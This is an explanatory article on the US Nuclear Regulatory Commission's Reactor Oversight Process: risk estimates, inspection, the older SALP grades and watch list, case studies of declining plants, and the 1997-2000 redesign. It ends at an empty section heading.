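# The Reactor Oversight Process: performance indicators and graded inspection of US nuclear plants

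## What a reactor regulator has to find out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, uses the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to watch each commercial nuclear power plant. Since April 2000, it has collected a set of numbers from every plant each quarter, ranked its inspectors' findings by their effect on risk, and used a published table to determine its response. Before then, NRC managers graded plants largely by judgement.

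The agency cannot measure safety by counting serious accidents, because there have been so few. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by NRC staff, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) found one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation, at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) From this they estimated a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident in some 3,300 reactor-years. Their 90% range runs from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, an eightyfold spread. The calculation also treats all the plants as identical and unchanging, an assumption they call flawed.

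The NRC has to find out whether a particular plant is getting worse, and a better count would not help much with that. Suppose a plant's accident frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year and neglect makes it ten times higher. The neglected plant would still go 2,000 years, on average, between accidents, and its chance of having one in the next decade would be 0.5 per cent. Both the sound plant and the neglected one would probably go ten years without an accident, so the regulator has to work from lesser signs, such as sudden shutdowns, pumps that fail their tests and unfinished repairs. It then needs a way to tell which of these signs matter.

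### Shutdowns and backups

A reactor core is an array of fuel rods that heat water by nuclear fission. When something goes wrong, the operators or an automatic system can stop the fission within seconds by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core, a rapid shutdown called a scram. The fuel still produces heat after a scram, at first several per cent of full power, because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. Water must therefore keep flowing through the core. If the flow stops for long enough, the water level falls, the exposed fuel overheats and the fuel rods begin to fail. Siu and colleagues note that at Three Mile Island the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered.

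A scram shows that the shutdown equipment worked, but also that something upset the plant badly enough to require it. Each such upset also requires cooling equipment to work, so a plant that scrams often depends on that equipment more often.

Designers protect against equipment failure with redundancy, installing two or more of each key component so that a second pump or generator can take over if the first fails. They also put physical barriers between the fuel and the public. The NRC's plain-language guide *Reactor Oversight Process* lists three: the sealed fuel rods, the steel reactor vessel with its piping, and the reinforced concrete containment building.

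Redundancy makes plants safer but also harder to judge from outside. A standby pump that would not start has no effect on the electricity the plant sells, so the fault may go unnoticed for months. During that time the plant has less protection than its designers intended, and the only way to know is to test the pump or read the records of a test.

### Putting a number on risk

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to compare problems as different as a faulty pump and a poorly trained control room crew. PRA is a model that estimates accident frequencies from the failure rates of equipment and people. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method. Analysts list the initiating events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw an event tree, a branching diagram of which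 protections work and which fail. Fault trees break each protective system down into the component failures that would disable it. The analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each branch, then add up the frequencies of the branches that end in the same outcome.

If the outcome is damage to the core, the total is the core damage frequency (CDF). A longer analysis gives the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly probability of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. ΔCDF is the difference between two estimates of CDF, for instance with and without a fault.

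To see how the calculation works, suppose a plant loses its connection to the power grid once every 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew still prevents core damage nine times in ten.

| Condition of the generators | Calculation | Core damage frequency, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
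| Both sound, failures independent | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both sound, but when one fails the other fails too in one case in ten | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One broken all year without anyone knowing | 0.05 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The hidden fault in the last row multiplies this part of the plant's risk by fifty, though the plant ran normally all year. The middle row covers common-cause failure. Bad fuel or a mistaken maintenance procedure can disable both generators at once, so the second one adds much less protection than it seems to. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, drew attention to such failures.

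Real assessments contain thousands of sequences. For 61 American reactors with reasonably complete estimates, Siu and colleagues found core damage frequencies between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, with an average near 5 × 10⁻⁵. Across the whole fleet, that adds up to about 0.005 a year, or a 5% chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States over ten years. Large early releases are rarer, averaging about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the NRC's working goals as a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵.

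After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, critics questioned PRA estimates because they were well below simple counts of accidents per reactor-year, and because no PRA had predicted what happened there. Siu and colleagues reply that the counts combine plants with different designs, sites and rules, and that a PRA lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and does not forecast the next one. They agree that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their modelling practices. For American plants the gap is about sixfold, but the PRA average falls within the wide range that the accident record allows, so the record neither confirms nor refutes the PRA estimates.

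The models' estimates are also uncertain. In older studies that calculated a range, the upper end was typically at least about ten times the lower end, and the ranges usually left out sabotage, ageing and errors in the model itself. ΔCDF is more reliable than CDF because the same mistakes mostly appear in both of the values being subtracted, so they tend to cancel. This is useful to a regulator who mainly wants to know how much a given fault raised the risk.

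All of these numbers also depend on people maintaining the plant roughly as modeled, so someone has to inspect the plant to check. If the generators in the table actually fail one time in ten, the first row is wrong by a factor of 25.

### Who watches a plant

The licensee, the company licensed to operate the plant, has the primary responsibility for its safety and does most of the work of finding problems. Its main tool is the corrective action program, an internal system for recording problems, ranking them by importance and tracking each one until it is fixed. The NRC relies heavily on this system. It leaves the licensee to fix the least significant problems that NRC inspectors find through the program, and follows up on only some of them. Inspectors therefore use the program's records both to learn what is broken and to judge whether the company is honest with itself about its problems.

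The NRC has also kept its own inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and there are about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and talk to employees about their safety concerns. Because residents live near a plant for years, they could grow too friendly with the people who run it. The NRC therefore requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend, and limits them to seven years at one plant.

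Specialists from the regional offices inspect areas that need particular expertise, such as fire protection, radiation and security. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* reports that they conduct 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year.

The third organization that monitors the plants is the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear companies founded it in December 1979, after the government's inquiry into Three Mile Island, and they fund it entirely. INPO sends teams to evaluate how well each plant is run and scores every site from 1, the best, to 4, but it does not publish the scores. Licensees let NRC staff read the evaluations, and the staff use them to check whether their own process has missed anything. Secrecy may well make plant workers franker with INPO's teams, but it also prevents the public from comparing INPO's assessment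 of a plant with the NRC's.

The NRC can inspect "only a relatively small sample" of a plant's round-the-clock activities, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2005 inspectors spent an average of 77 hours a week on each plant, about the working time of two people. The baseline inspection, the minimum that the NRC requires at every site, takes less time. An NRC commissioner, commenting on a vote in 2026, gave estimates of 2,165 hours per site per year in 2000 and about 2,000 just before the vote. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction from that vote and related changes at 38%, which would leave about 1,240 hours a year, or 24 a week.

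Inspectors use risk estimates to choose their sample, so a backup generator gets more attention than a parking lot light. This makes good use of limited hours, but it depends on the risk model ranking the most important equipment near the top. The sample also has to be representative. If an inspector finds that three out of ten repairs were done badly, the result is useful for what it suggests about the hundreds of repairs that nobody from the NRC saw.

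### Late signs, early signs and broken rules

Safety specialists call a measure lagging if it records failures that have already happened, such as a count of last year's scrams. A leading measure changes before a failure, while there is still time to act. Examples are signs that workers have begun to skip steps in procedures or that known faults keep coming back after repair.

Whether scrams and pump failures are leading or lagging indicators depends on what the regulator is trying to foresee. They come long before core damage, so they give early warning of an accident, but they may come late in the decline of the organisation that runs the plant. Inspectors told GAO that when a plant deteriorates, the cause is often a weak corrective action program, human error or complacent management. Equipment built with generous margins can keep working for some time under such management, so the scram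 count stays low.

Early signs of decline are hard to measure. Two inspectors will agree on how many times a reactor scrammed, but they may disagree about whether its managers have become complacent. GAO's auditors considered the slow detection of early decline an important weakness of the oversight process, while some industry officials feared that grading such intangible things would bring back the subjectivity the process was supposed to remove.

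Compliance is also a separate matter, because a plant can run a real risk without breaking any rule. GAO's auditors give the example of fire pumps, which a licensee may plan to use to cool the reactor in an accident. The regulations attach special requirements to "safety-related" equipment, but that category usually doesn't include fire pumps. If the pumps are in bad condition, the chance of core damage goes up, yet the licensee may have violated nothing. A licensee also has to correct violations that hardly change the odds of an accident, such as a worker's failure to wear the proper radiation detector.

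Siu and colleagues stress that the NRC treats risk estimates as one input to its decisions, alongside compliance, safety margins and layers of defence. It does not drop rules solely because they seem to have little effect on estimated risk. The estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so there is a good case for keeping margins that appear unnecessary in the model.

### The process in outline

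NRC's *ROP Framework* divides a plant's performance into seven areas, called cornerstones, which range from preventing upsets to planning for emergencies. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the agency assesses these areas using numbers the licensee reports and a sample of the plant's work that inspectors check.

The NRC uses two kinds of information. The first is performance indicators, such as the rate of unplanned scrams. The licensee calculates these and reports them every quarter, and the NRC compares each with fixed thresholds. The second is inspection findings, which are shortcomings by the licensee that are more than minor. NRC staff use the significance determination process to estimate how much each finding added to risk, often by estimating the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF), as in the generator example.

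Every indicator and finding is coloured Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of rising significance. A Green indicator is a number within the expected range, while a Green finding is still something the licensee did wrong, though of very low significance.

The NRC then enters the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets out its response in five steps. A plant with nothing worse than Green gets only the baseline inspection. White, Yellow and Red results bring supplemental inspections, which examine causes in more depth as the results get worse, and meetings with more senior officials. At the most serious step, the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The NRC posts the colours and the reasons for them on its website, except for security matters, so a plant's neighbours can see the same results as its managers and use the table to work out how the agency should respond.

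## Grades and the watch list, 1980 to 1998

Before the NRC adopted fixed thresholds, its regional managers graded every plant every year or two, and its most senior managers met twice a year to list the plants that worried them most. Both groups reviewed a large amount of evidence and formed a judgment without using a formula. By the mid-1990s, the industry was criticizing this system as subjective, and Congress's auditors were criticizing it as too lenient.

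### Report cards

The NRC was already grading reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, NRC staff issued letter grades twice a year. The lowest grade was C, for acceptable, and Three Mile Island had received B's before the accident.

In 1980, as part of the response to the Three Mile Island accident, NRC staff proposed the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). They wanted it to identify unacceptable performance, to help managers decide where to send inspectors, and to hold the regional offices to one national standard. The assessments were annual at first, but by the 1990s each plant received one every 12 to 24 months.

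Assessors originally graded each plant in seven functional areas. In 1993 the NRC cut these to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support, which combined areas as different as radiation protection and security. In each area a plant received a Category 1 (superior), 2 (good) or 3 (acceptable), with no failing grade.

NRC staff first summarised the evidence, including inspection reports, violations, performance indicators and the licensee's own assessments. A board of senior managers then reviewed it, giving most weight to the last six months, and recommended grades to the regional administrator, the head of the NRC's regional office. The board had four members until October 1995 and three afterwards, two from the region and one from headquarters (Taylor 1996, *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*). A plant with 1s in every area got less inspection and went 24 months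 until its next assessment. A 3 in any area brought more inspection of that area. In fiscal year 1995 the NRC issued 44 SALP reports, in which seven sites earned all 1s and six got at least one 3.

The NRC wanted more from SALP than a score, so its manual, *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988), told assessors to concentrate on understanding the reasons for a licensee's performance. This gave them a great deal of freedom. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, argues that the assessment areas were so broad and the assessment periods so long that assessors could easily pick out a few examples to support a preconceived view.

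Licensees especially disliked the numerical scores. When the NRC asked for comments in 1995, it received 22 responses, 21 of them from companies that ran about two-thirds of the country's reactors. More than half objected to the scores, although the questionnaire had not mentioned them. Taylor records complaints that the grades were based on opinion, and that investors and state regulators took 1, 2 and 3 to mean good, fair and fail. One group of managers said a licensee should be able to predict its own grades. The Commission, the up to five appointees who head the NRC, had heard such objections for seven years and had kept the scores each time.

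### The senior managers' list

In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, the water a plant pumps in to carry heat away from the reactor. The following year the NRC's top staff official admitted in a memorandum that the agency had not always promptly recognised the signs of a declining plant. The NRC responded with the Senior Management Meeting, which brought together the regional administrators and the heads of the headquarters offices about every six months.

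At screening meetings before the full meeting, managers reviewed the data on every reactor and chose which to discuss. At the full meeting, managers could decide to send a "trending letter" to the licensee of a plant that was getting markedly worse. The next step was the watch list, which brought more inspections and much publicity. Plants in Category 3 of the list had to stay shut until the NRC approved their restart.

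According to NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), a plant on the watch list usually faced a meeting with the Commission and a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million. The document also reports that regional administrators could veto the meeting's decisions, and that the results did not always match the plant's data.

The NRC also sent diagnostic evaluation teams to look for the causes of poor performance at particular plants. Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, said in 1994 that the agency was trying to use more of these teams and send them before a plant was in trouble.

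The managers also had performance indicators, which the NRC began developing in 1986. It first tested 17 candidates on 50 reactors, and by the 1990s it was collecting eight indicators each quarter.

| Indicator | What it recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic scrams while critical | Unplanned automatic scrams while the reactor was running |
| Safety system actuations | Starts of certain emergency cooling or emergency power equipment |
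| Significant events | Events with an actual or potential threat to public health and safety |
| Safety system failures | Events or conditions that could have kept a safety system from working |
| Forced outage rate | Share of possible generating time lost to forced shutdowns |
| Equipment forced outages | Forced outages from equipment failure, per 1,000 hours of reactor operation |
| Collective radiation exposure | Total radiation dose to the plant's workers |
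| Cause codes | Reasons for events, such as operator error or poor maintenance, in six categories |

The NRC had originally selected the backlog of unfinished maintenance as an indicator too, but dropped it because the industry objected. Growing backlogs were later one of the signs of decline at Millstone. Licensees supplied most of the data, and officials told GAO that there had been no concerted effort to check it. Still, the indicators seem to have been informative, since an NRC review found that in many cases a plant's numbers had worsened one to two years before NRC managers put it on the watch list.

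### Three plants in decline

In May 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO) published *Nuclear Regulation*, a review requested by Senators Joseph Lieberman and Joseph Biden. Its auditors spent about a year examining NRC records and interviewing inspectors, plant managers and outside experts. They found 14 plants on the watch list, the most since 1988. Over 11 years the NRC had listed 41 plants, or 37% of the country's 110. Twenty-four of the 41 had stayed on the list for two years or more, including two at Dresden in Illinois (7 years) and two at Browns Ferry in Alabama (10 years). The NRC had created the list so that it could step in early, but these long stays suggest that listing a plant often failed to get it fixed quickly.

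The auditors also studied Salem in New Jersey, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska in detail. They picked sites under an NRC restart order or plan, which required the licensee to fix a list of problems before running its reactors again. Studying known failures can show how the NRC handled declines, but not how often it prevented them. The NRC pointed out that its managers had discussed 43 other plants without putting them on the watch list, and GAO did not trace what happened to those plants.

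| Plant | First discussed by senior managers | Shut down by licensee | Put on watch list | Safety system failures per year, 1989–96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salem 1 and 2 | January 1990 | May and June 1995 | January 1997 | about 5 |
| Millstone 2 | June 1991 | February 1996 | January 1996 | about 7 |
| Cooper | June 1993 | May 1994 | Never | about 6 |
| Industry average | | | | about 3 |

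Staff told the senior managers in January 1990 that personnel errors at Salem were increasing and that its corrective action program was often ineffective, three years before the plant's SALP grades began to fall. In January 1995 a flow valve at Unit 2 stopped opening automatically. The plant's operating rules gave the licensee three days to fix it or shut the reactor down. The staff decided that the valve was working because workers could still open it by hand, and the reactor ran for more than four months. After the licensee closed both units, the NRC listed 43 technical problems for it to solve before restarting. The agency had known about 38 of them before the shutdown. It put Salem on the watch list 19 months after the second unit closed, and admitted that it should have done so much sooner.

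At Millstone in 1993, workers tried about 30 times over 74 days to repair a leaking valve on Unit 2 without shutting the reactor down, and ended up making the leak worse. The NRC's senior resident inspector recommended a shutdown, but regional managers refused because they saw no regulatory basis for ordering one. The NRC later fined the licensee $237,500, slightly less than one day's shutdown would have cost it. According to the NRC's inspector general, a stream of new programs and reorganisations at Millstone had "lulled" NRC staff into giving the licensee too much time. NRC managers discussed Unit 2 at nearly every watch list meeting from June 1991 but put it on the list only in January 1996, a month before it closed. The NRC then discovered that Millstone had been running outside its approved design for years. Its inspectors had not known the extent of the problem, and Shirley Jackson,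 then the NRC's chairman, said the agency had stopped inspecting for such problems too early.

The NRC failed to detect problems at Cooper. In May 1994 neither of the plant's emergency generators worked as required when tested. The licensee had gone 20 years without a required test of the system that keeps radioactivity from leaking out, and when it did the test, the leak rate was three times the limit. In earlier tests of the control room's air pressure, staff had got passing results by adjusting the pressure in neighbouring buildings. NRC officials had assumed that Cooper was an above-average plant, so they rarely sent special inspections to look for hidden faults. More inspection hours alone would not have been enough, since inspectors in 1989 spent at least 50% more time at Cooper than at the average plant. The NRC sent Cooper three trending letters in a row in 1994 and 1995 but never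 put it on the watch list.

The NRC replied that none of these problems had justified ordering a running plant to close, because redundant equipment still left an adequate margin of safety. It accepted that the margins had shrunk. GAO answered that redundancy protects the public only if a plant matches its design, and that the NRC could no longer be sure that plants did. The example of Cooper's two generators supports GAO's argument.

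### Scoring the list

The NRC also had doubts, and in 1996 it hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to study the Senior Management Meetings. The consultants read the records from 1992 to 1996 and interviewed more than 30 people, including senior NRC managers, resident inspectors and utility executives. They also built a numerical score to compare with the managers' decisions. The NRC's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997) records the staff's explanation of the score to the Commission.

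The score used nine quarterly figures: the seven indicators in the table other than cause codes, the number of allegations about the plant, and the dollar value of its fines. Any figure above twice the industry average counted as a hit. A plant's score was its total hits over the last four quarters, so the maximum was 9 × 4 = 36. The average plant scored five or six.

One unnamed plant reached 16 hits at the end of 1991 and stayed near that level through 1995. Under Andersen's trial criteria, the NRC would have sent it a trending letter in 1992 and listed it in 1993. The managers actually listed it in January 1996. (Those dates fit Millstone.)

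Andersen concluded that the plants on the list belonged there, but the managers had sometimes been slow and had treated similar plants differently. According to GAO, Andersen identified 10 unlisted plants with indicators like those of listed plants. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan suggested that some plants were left off because they "limp along" with poor numbers for years, in one case a decade, without a striking event to get the managers' attention.

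In the interviews, few if any of the senior managers named the indicators as a main basis for their decisions. They gave more weight to new executives, reorganisations and improvement plans, which two observers could easily judge differently. They also tended to defer to the regional administrator, who knew the plant best. *Staff Action Plan to Improve the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Callan, 1997) reports Andersen's finding that there were "no clear criteria" for the various levels of NRC action.

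The score had problems too. Richard Barrett, the NRC official who presented it, told the commissioners, "We have no base truth here", meaning that nobody had an independent way to know which plants should have been listed. He called the four-quarter total arbitrary. The threshold was twice the average, so it became stricter as the industry improved. By 1997 the average plant had less than half a scram per quarter, and a single scram counted as a hit. A plant that was shut down could not scram, which made it look better. The consultants had not tested how much such choices affected the results, and they did not intend the score for evaluating operating reactors. The 10 plants are therefore good evidence of inconsistency, but much weaker evidence that the NRC had overlooked dangerous plants.

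### Too subjective or too patient

The industry had presented its own criticism of the NRC in 1994. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to survey executives at all 44 companies that operated reactors. The resulting report criticized regulation as inconsistent and subjective and described a fear of retribution among licensees who disagreed with inspectors. At the meeting recorded in NRC's *Briefing by Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) on Their Nuclear Regulatory Review Study* (1994), Selin objected that the report stated executives' opinions as facts. Leonard Wass, who had led the study, agreed that it reflected the industry's viewpoint and that the claims had not been independently verified.

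Phillip Bayne, NEI's president, pointed out that the NRC's own indicators showed a marked improvement across the industry since the mid-1980s and a narrowing gap between the best and worst quarters of plants. Average SALP scores, however, had hardly moved since 1986 and 1987. He argued that either the indicators missed something or the graders had raised their standards without saying so. Selin answered that the two measures agreed fairly well on which plants were good and bad. He also denied that expectations had risen, but asked the industry to take that "on faith because it's hard to show".

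The two sides also disagreed about whether inspectors applied the rules differently. Selin had compared the number of violations before and after a new senior resident inspector took over, and found a change of more than 15% at only about five of 44 sites. Linn Draper, NEI's chairman, pointed out that the number would also stay steady if licensees did whatever each new inspector wanted.

GAO complained that the NRC tolerated problems it knew about, while licensees felt that it bullied them. Both can be true, because without clear criteria an inspector could press a licensee to go beyond the rules on a small matter, while a regional manager at Millstone could find no basis for acting on a large one. Several current and former inspectors told GAO that they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. Better criteria would probably have helped with both complaints, but GAO also blamed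 a culture of tolerating problems, which a table of thresholds would not necessarily change.

### What judgement could see

Selin told the industry that the NRC would not give up overall assessments. Before Three Mile Island, regulators had seen many faults at a plant, but nobody had warned of a wider problem because the faults were all different. Selin thought it could not be chance that some plants repeatedly got into trouble. Event counts were also too small to rely on at a single plant. It would make little sense to inspect a plant 20% more because it had two scrams in a year instead of one.

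There was some evidence for this view. Andersen's study found two plants on the watch list that the indicators alone would not have identified, and nobody the consultants interviewed thought any plant had been listed by mistake. In another case, two reactors had similar numbers, although one had been on the NRC's list of good performers for almost four years and the other on the watch list. The NRC official who compared them explained that the good plant's managers reported cautiously and counted events that other plants would have left out. A formula would have penalised the plant for this, but someone who knew the plant could allow for it.

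People on site could also notice things that no indicator covered. A former senior resident inspector at Millstone described watching the maintenance backlog grow and the managers become less responsive to the NRC over several years. According to Andersen, such signs of weak management usually appear well before scrams and equipment failures when a plant declines. The NRC's senior managers were reasonably good at noticing decline but poor at deciding when to act on it. At Salem and Millstone, they identified the trouble in their discussions more than four years before the shutdowns.

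Andersen proposed a compromise called a rebuttable presumption. A bad enough score would put a plant on the list unless someone at the meeting could justify leaving it off, and the NRC would record the reasons. This would still have used the managers' knowledge while making it harder for them to wait for the next improvement plan.

In April 1997 Callan, then the NRC's top staff official, promised a corrected score for the June 1998 meeting, along with new measures of how well plants were managed. A GAO report the following month went further, recommending that inspectors assess managers' competence at every plant. The NRC agreed that competence was "instrumental" to safety but, as GAO later recorded, rejected the recommendation. By the summer of 1998, with Congress pressing for broader change, the agency was considering replacing the whole system.

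## How the new process was made, 1997 to 2000

In June 1997, a year before a Senate committee proposed to shrink the agency, the NRC began a review of all the ways it assessed plants. According to the NRC, its staff had a replacement ready by March 1998. It would still have based each assessment on inspectors' findings, but used a points system to make the results more consistent. By January 1999 the staff had a very different design that drew heavily on an industry proposal.

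### Pressure from outside

The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) attributes the change to industry complaints, which led the NRC's congressional overseers to demand more objective criteria and more latitude for licensees. In *Near Death*, the agency's historian, Wellock, also cites electricity deregulation, better performance across the fleet, and the troubles at Millstone and Maine Yankee.

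Most of these causes came up on 30 July 1998, when a Senate subcommittee held its first oversight hearing on the NRC in more than four years. The transcript is in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999). Joe Colvin, by then NEI's president, testified that as electricity markets opened to competition, the regulatory process, not the cost of fuel, was the industry's largest business uncertainty. Steven Fetter of the credit rating agency Fitch said that a utility with a plant on the watch list usually faced a lower share price and higher borrowing costs. One chief executive had told Fetter that every plant in the country was "10 minutes away from being off line for a year or two".

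The plants had also improved. INPO combined ten performance measures into an index with a maximum of 100, and the industry's score rose from 43 in 1985 to 86 in 1997. Over the same period, the NRC's count of significant events fell by a factor of about 20. Yet citations for the least serious class of violation had roughly tripled in three years, and it seemed to licensees that they were getting more citations for running better plants. Jackson, the NRC's chairman, attributed the rise partly to an effort to get inspectors in different regions to document problems the same way.

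Senator Lieberman recalled that Connecticut's four reactors, including those at Millstone, had gone from among the best run in the industry to the watch list, and that all four had shut down. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the hearing that nine plants across the country were in shutdowns lasting many months. He blamed owners who had lost track of how their safety equipment was supposed to work, rather than petty citations.

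The month before, Jackson (1998) warned in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Senate Appropriations Committee was about to consider eliminating more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 jobs. More than 500 of those jobs were in power plant oversight, nearly 40% of the staff who did that work. The committee's draft report compared the NRC's staff with the smaller staffs of the French and Japanese regulators. Jackson objected that France had one national utility with three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs. The foreign figures also left out safety research.

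Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico chaired the subcommittee that handled the NRC's budget. He later wrote in a memoir that he had threatened to cut the agency's funding by a third if he kept hearing complaints from the industry, according to *The past and future of nuclear regulation* (von Hippel, 2019). Domenici may have overrated his influence, and the NRC's review was already a year old. But Commissioner Nils Diaz told the July hearing there was "no doubt" that congressional oversight had accelerated change. The pressure probably explains the speed of the reform, and perhaps its direction, better than it explains the decision to reform.

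### What each side wanted

In March 1998 the NRC staff proposed giving inspectors' findings points according to their safety significance, then comparing the total in each area of performance with thresholds. On 30 June the Commission let the staff seek public comment but raised three concerns: enforcement seemed to be driving the assessment, the plan relied on numerical scores, and it used colours for the rating categories. The staff had returned to using colours by January 1999.

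NEI started from how an accident physically unfolds. It wanted the NRC to check, mainly by using objective indicators, that upsets were rare, that safety systems worked and that the barriers around the fuel were sound. Thresholds would divide each indicator into three bands: one in which the utility dealt with its own problems, one in which the NRC stepped in, and one in which performance was unacceptable. Colvin had taken part in five earlier attempts at reform and had seen little fundamental change. This time he asked Congress to authorise the NRC's budget one year at a time until Congress was satisfied.

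Lochbaum agreed with the industry that the NRC was subjective and inconsistent, but wanted objective standards for a different purpose: to decide when a problem plant must shut down and when it may restart. He also distrusted the risk estimates behind the industry's plan because they assumed a plant's equipment matched its design. The owners of Big Rock Point in Michigan had just reported that one of its safety systems would not have worked during the last 13 years of the plant's life. Lochbaum wanted such problems fixed at every plant before the NRC relied more heavily on risk models.

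The staff held a four-day public workshop starting on 28 September 1998, where the parties reached general agreement on the principles. The NRC also received 26 written comments, 19 of them from the industry side. All the respondents opposed formal recognition of superior plants, and most opposed keeping the watch list. When the staff's design appeared, Lochbaum praised it as comprehensive and thorough in his Senate testimony, *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*.

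### Three areas and seven cornerstones

*Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999), a staff paper numbered SECY-99-007 and dated 8 January 1999, set out the design. Its author of record was William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations. The paper divided the agency's mission of protecting the public into three strategic areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards (protection against sabotage and theft). The staff then identified the most important elements of each area, which became the seven cornerstones. For each cornerstone, they asked what needed measuring, whether an indicator could measure it adequately, and what inspectors would have to add.

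| Cornerstone | Purpose | Example of a proposed indicator | Example of a matter left to inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating events | Keep upsets that could start an accident rare | Unplanned scrams | Fire and flood protection |
| Mitigating systems | Keep the equipment that responds to upsets ready and working | Share of time that safety equipment is unavailable | Permanent changes to the plant |
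| Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel rods, cooling system and containment sound | Radioactivity in the cooling water | Work during refuelling |
| Emergency preparedness | Make sure the plant can carry out its emergency plan | Performance in drills | Changes to the criteria for declaring an emergency |
| Public radiation safety | Limit the public's exposure from routine operation | Reportable releases | Shipping of radioactive material |
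| Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' exposure | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas | Workers' radiation practices |
| Physical protection (now security) | Guard against sabotage and theft | Availability of security equipment | Response to an attack |

The first four cornerstones make up reactor safety and follow the order of an accident. For a reactor to harm the public, something must upset the plant, then the equipment that should respond must fail, and then several barriers must fail, which leaves the emergency plan as the last protection.

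The last two columns of the table show how the staff divided the work between indicators and inspectors. Inspectors would cover any subject that had no indicator and supplement any indicator that covered its subject only partly. Where an indicator seemed sufficient, they would mainly check that the licensee had reported it correctly. At every plant they would also review how well the licensee found and fixed its own problems.

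The better an indicator seemed to cover a subject, the less the NRC would inspect that subject. This saved effort, but it made a bad indicator more harmful, because a misleading number could also reduce the inspection that might have exposed it. Checking the licensee's arithmetic would not help if the indicator measured the wrong thing.

The new rules would give the same weight to an indicator and an inspection finding that crossed corresponding thresholds. Fines and the number of citations would no longer count in the assessment, although the problems behind them would still count. The staff kept some room for judgement because plants are complex and differ.

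The NRC staff also tried the proposed indicators on plants the agency had previously rated poor, declining, average or superior. The indicators could generally distinguish the poor plants from the superior ones but were less good at identifying the average ones. Some of the poor plants had problems with design or other matters for which no valid indicator existed, and the staff left those to the inspectors. The trial was somewhat circular because it used the NRC's old ratings as the standard, and much of the case for reform was that those ratings were unreliable.

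### The assumption about people

The staff identified three "cross-cutting" areas where weaknesses can damage every part of a plant's performance: how well people do their work, whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns, and how well the licensee finds and corrects problems. The staff did not make these areas cornerstones, reasoning that such weaknesses are usually the root causes of trouble and so would show up in the indicators and inspection findings.

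The NRC's basis document explains why the staff concluded that they needed "no separate and distinct assessment of licensee safety culture". After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required better control rooms, emergency procedures and training. The staff considered these programs successful enough for the agency to move from improving human performance to monitoring it. If a plant's results were acceptable, the NRC would assume that its people's performance was too. If employees were afraid to speak up, the staff expected problems to continue until they pushed an indicator over a threshold or an inspector found them.

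The designers made a partial exception for problem-solving, because neither the indicators nor the other inspections covered it fully. In baseline inspections, inspectors would therefore examine the corrective action program directly, looking for rare but serious precursors of accidents and for faults that could disable several pieces of equipment at once.

The assumption was practical because it meant the NRC did not have to grade managers. At the July 1998 hearing, GAO's witness, Gary Jones, repeated the recommendation that inspectors report on management where it affected safety. The subcommittee's chairman, James Inhofe, was astonished that anyone would give a regulator that job, and Colvin called judging managers' day-to-day decisions "an inappropriate role for the agency".

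Even if a bad culture eventually shows up in the measured results, it may not do so while there is still time to act. The NRC learned at Davis-Besse in 2002 that a regulator that waits for those results loses some of the early warning that Arthur Andersen's consultants had seen in signs of weak management.

### Votes and a trial

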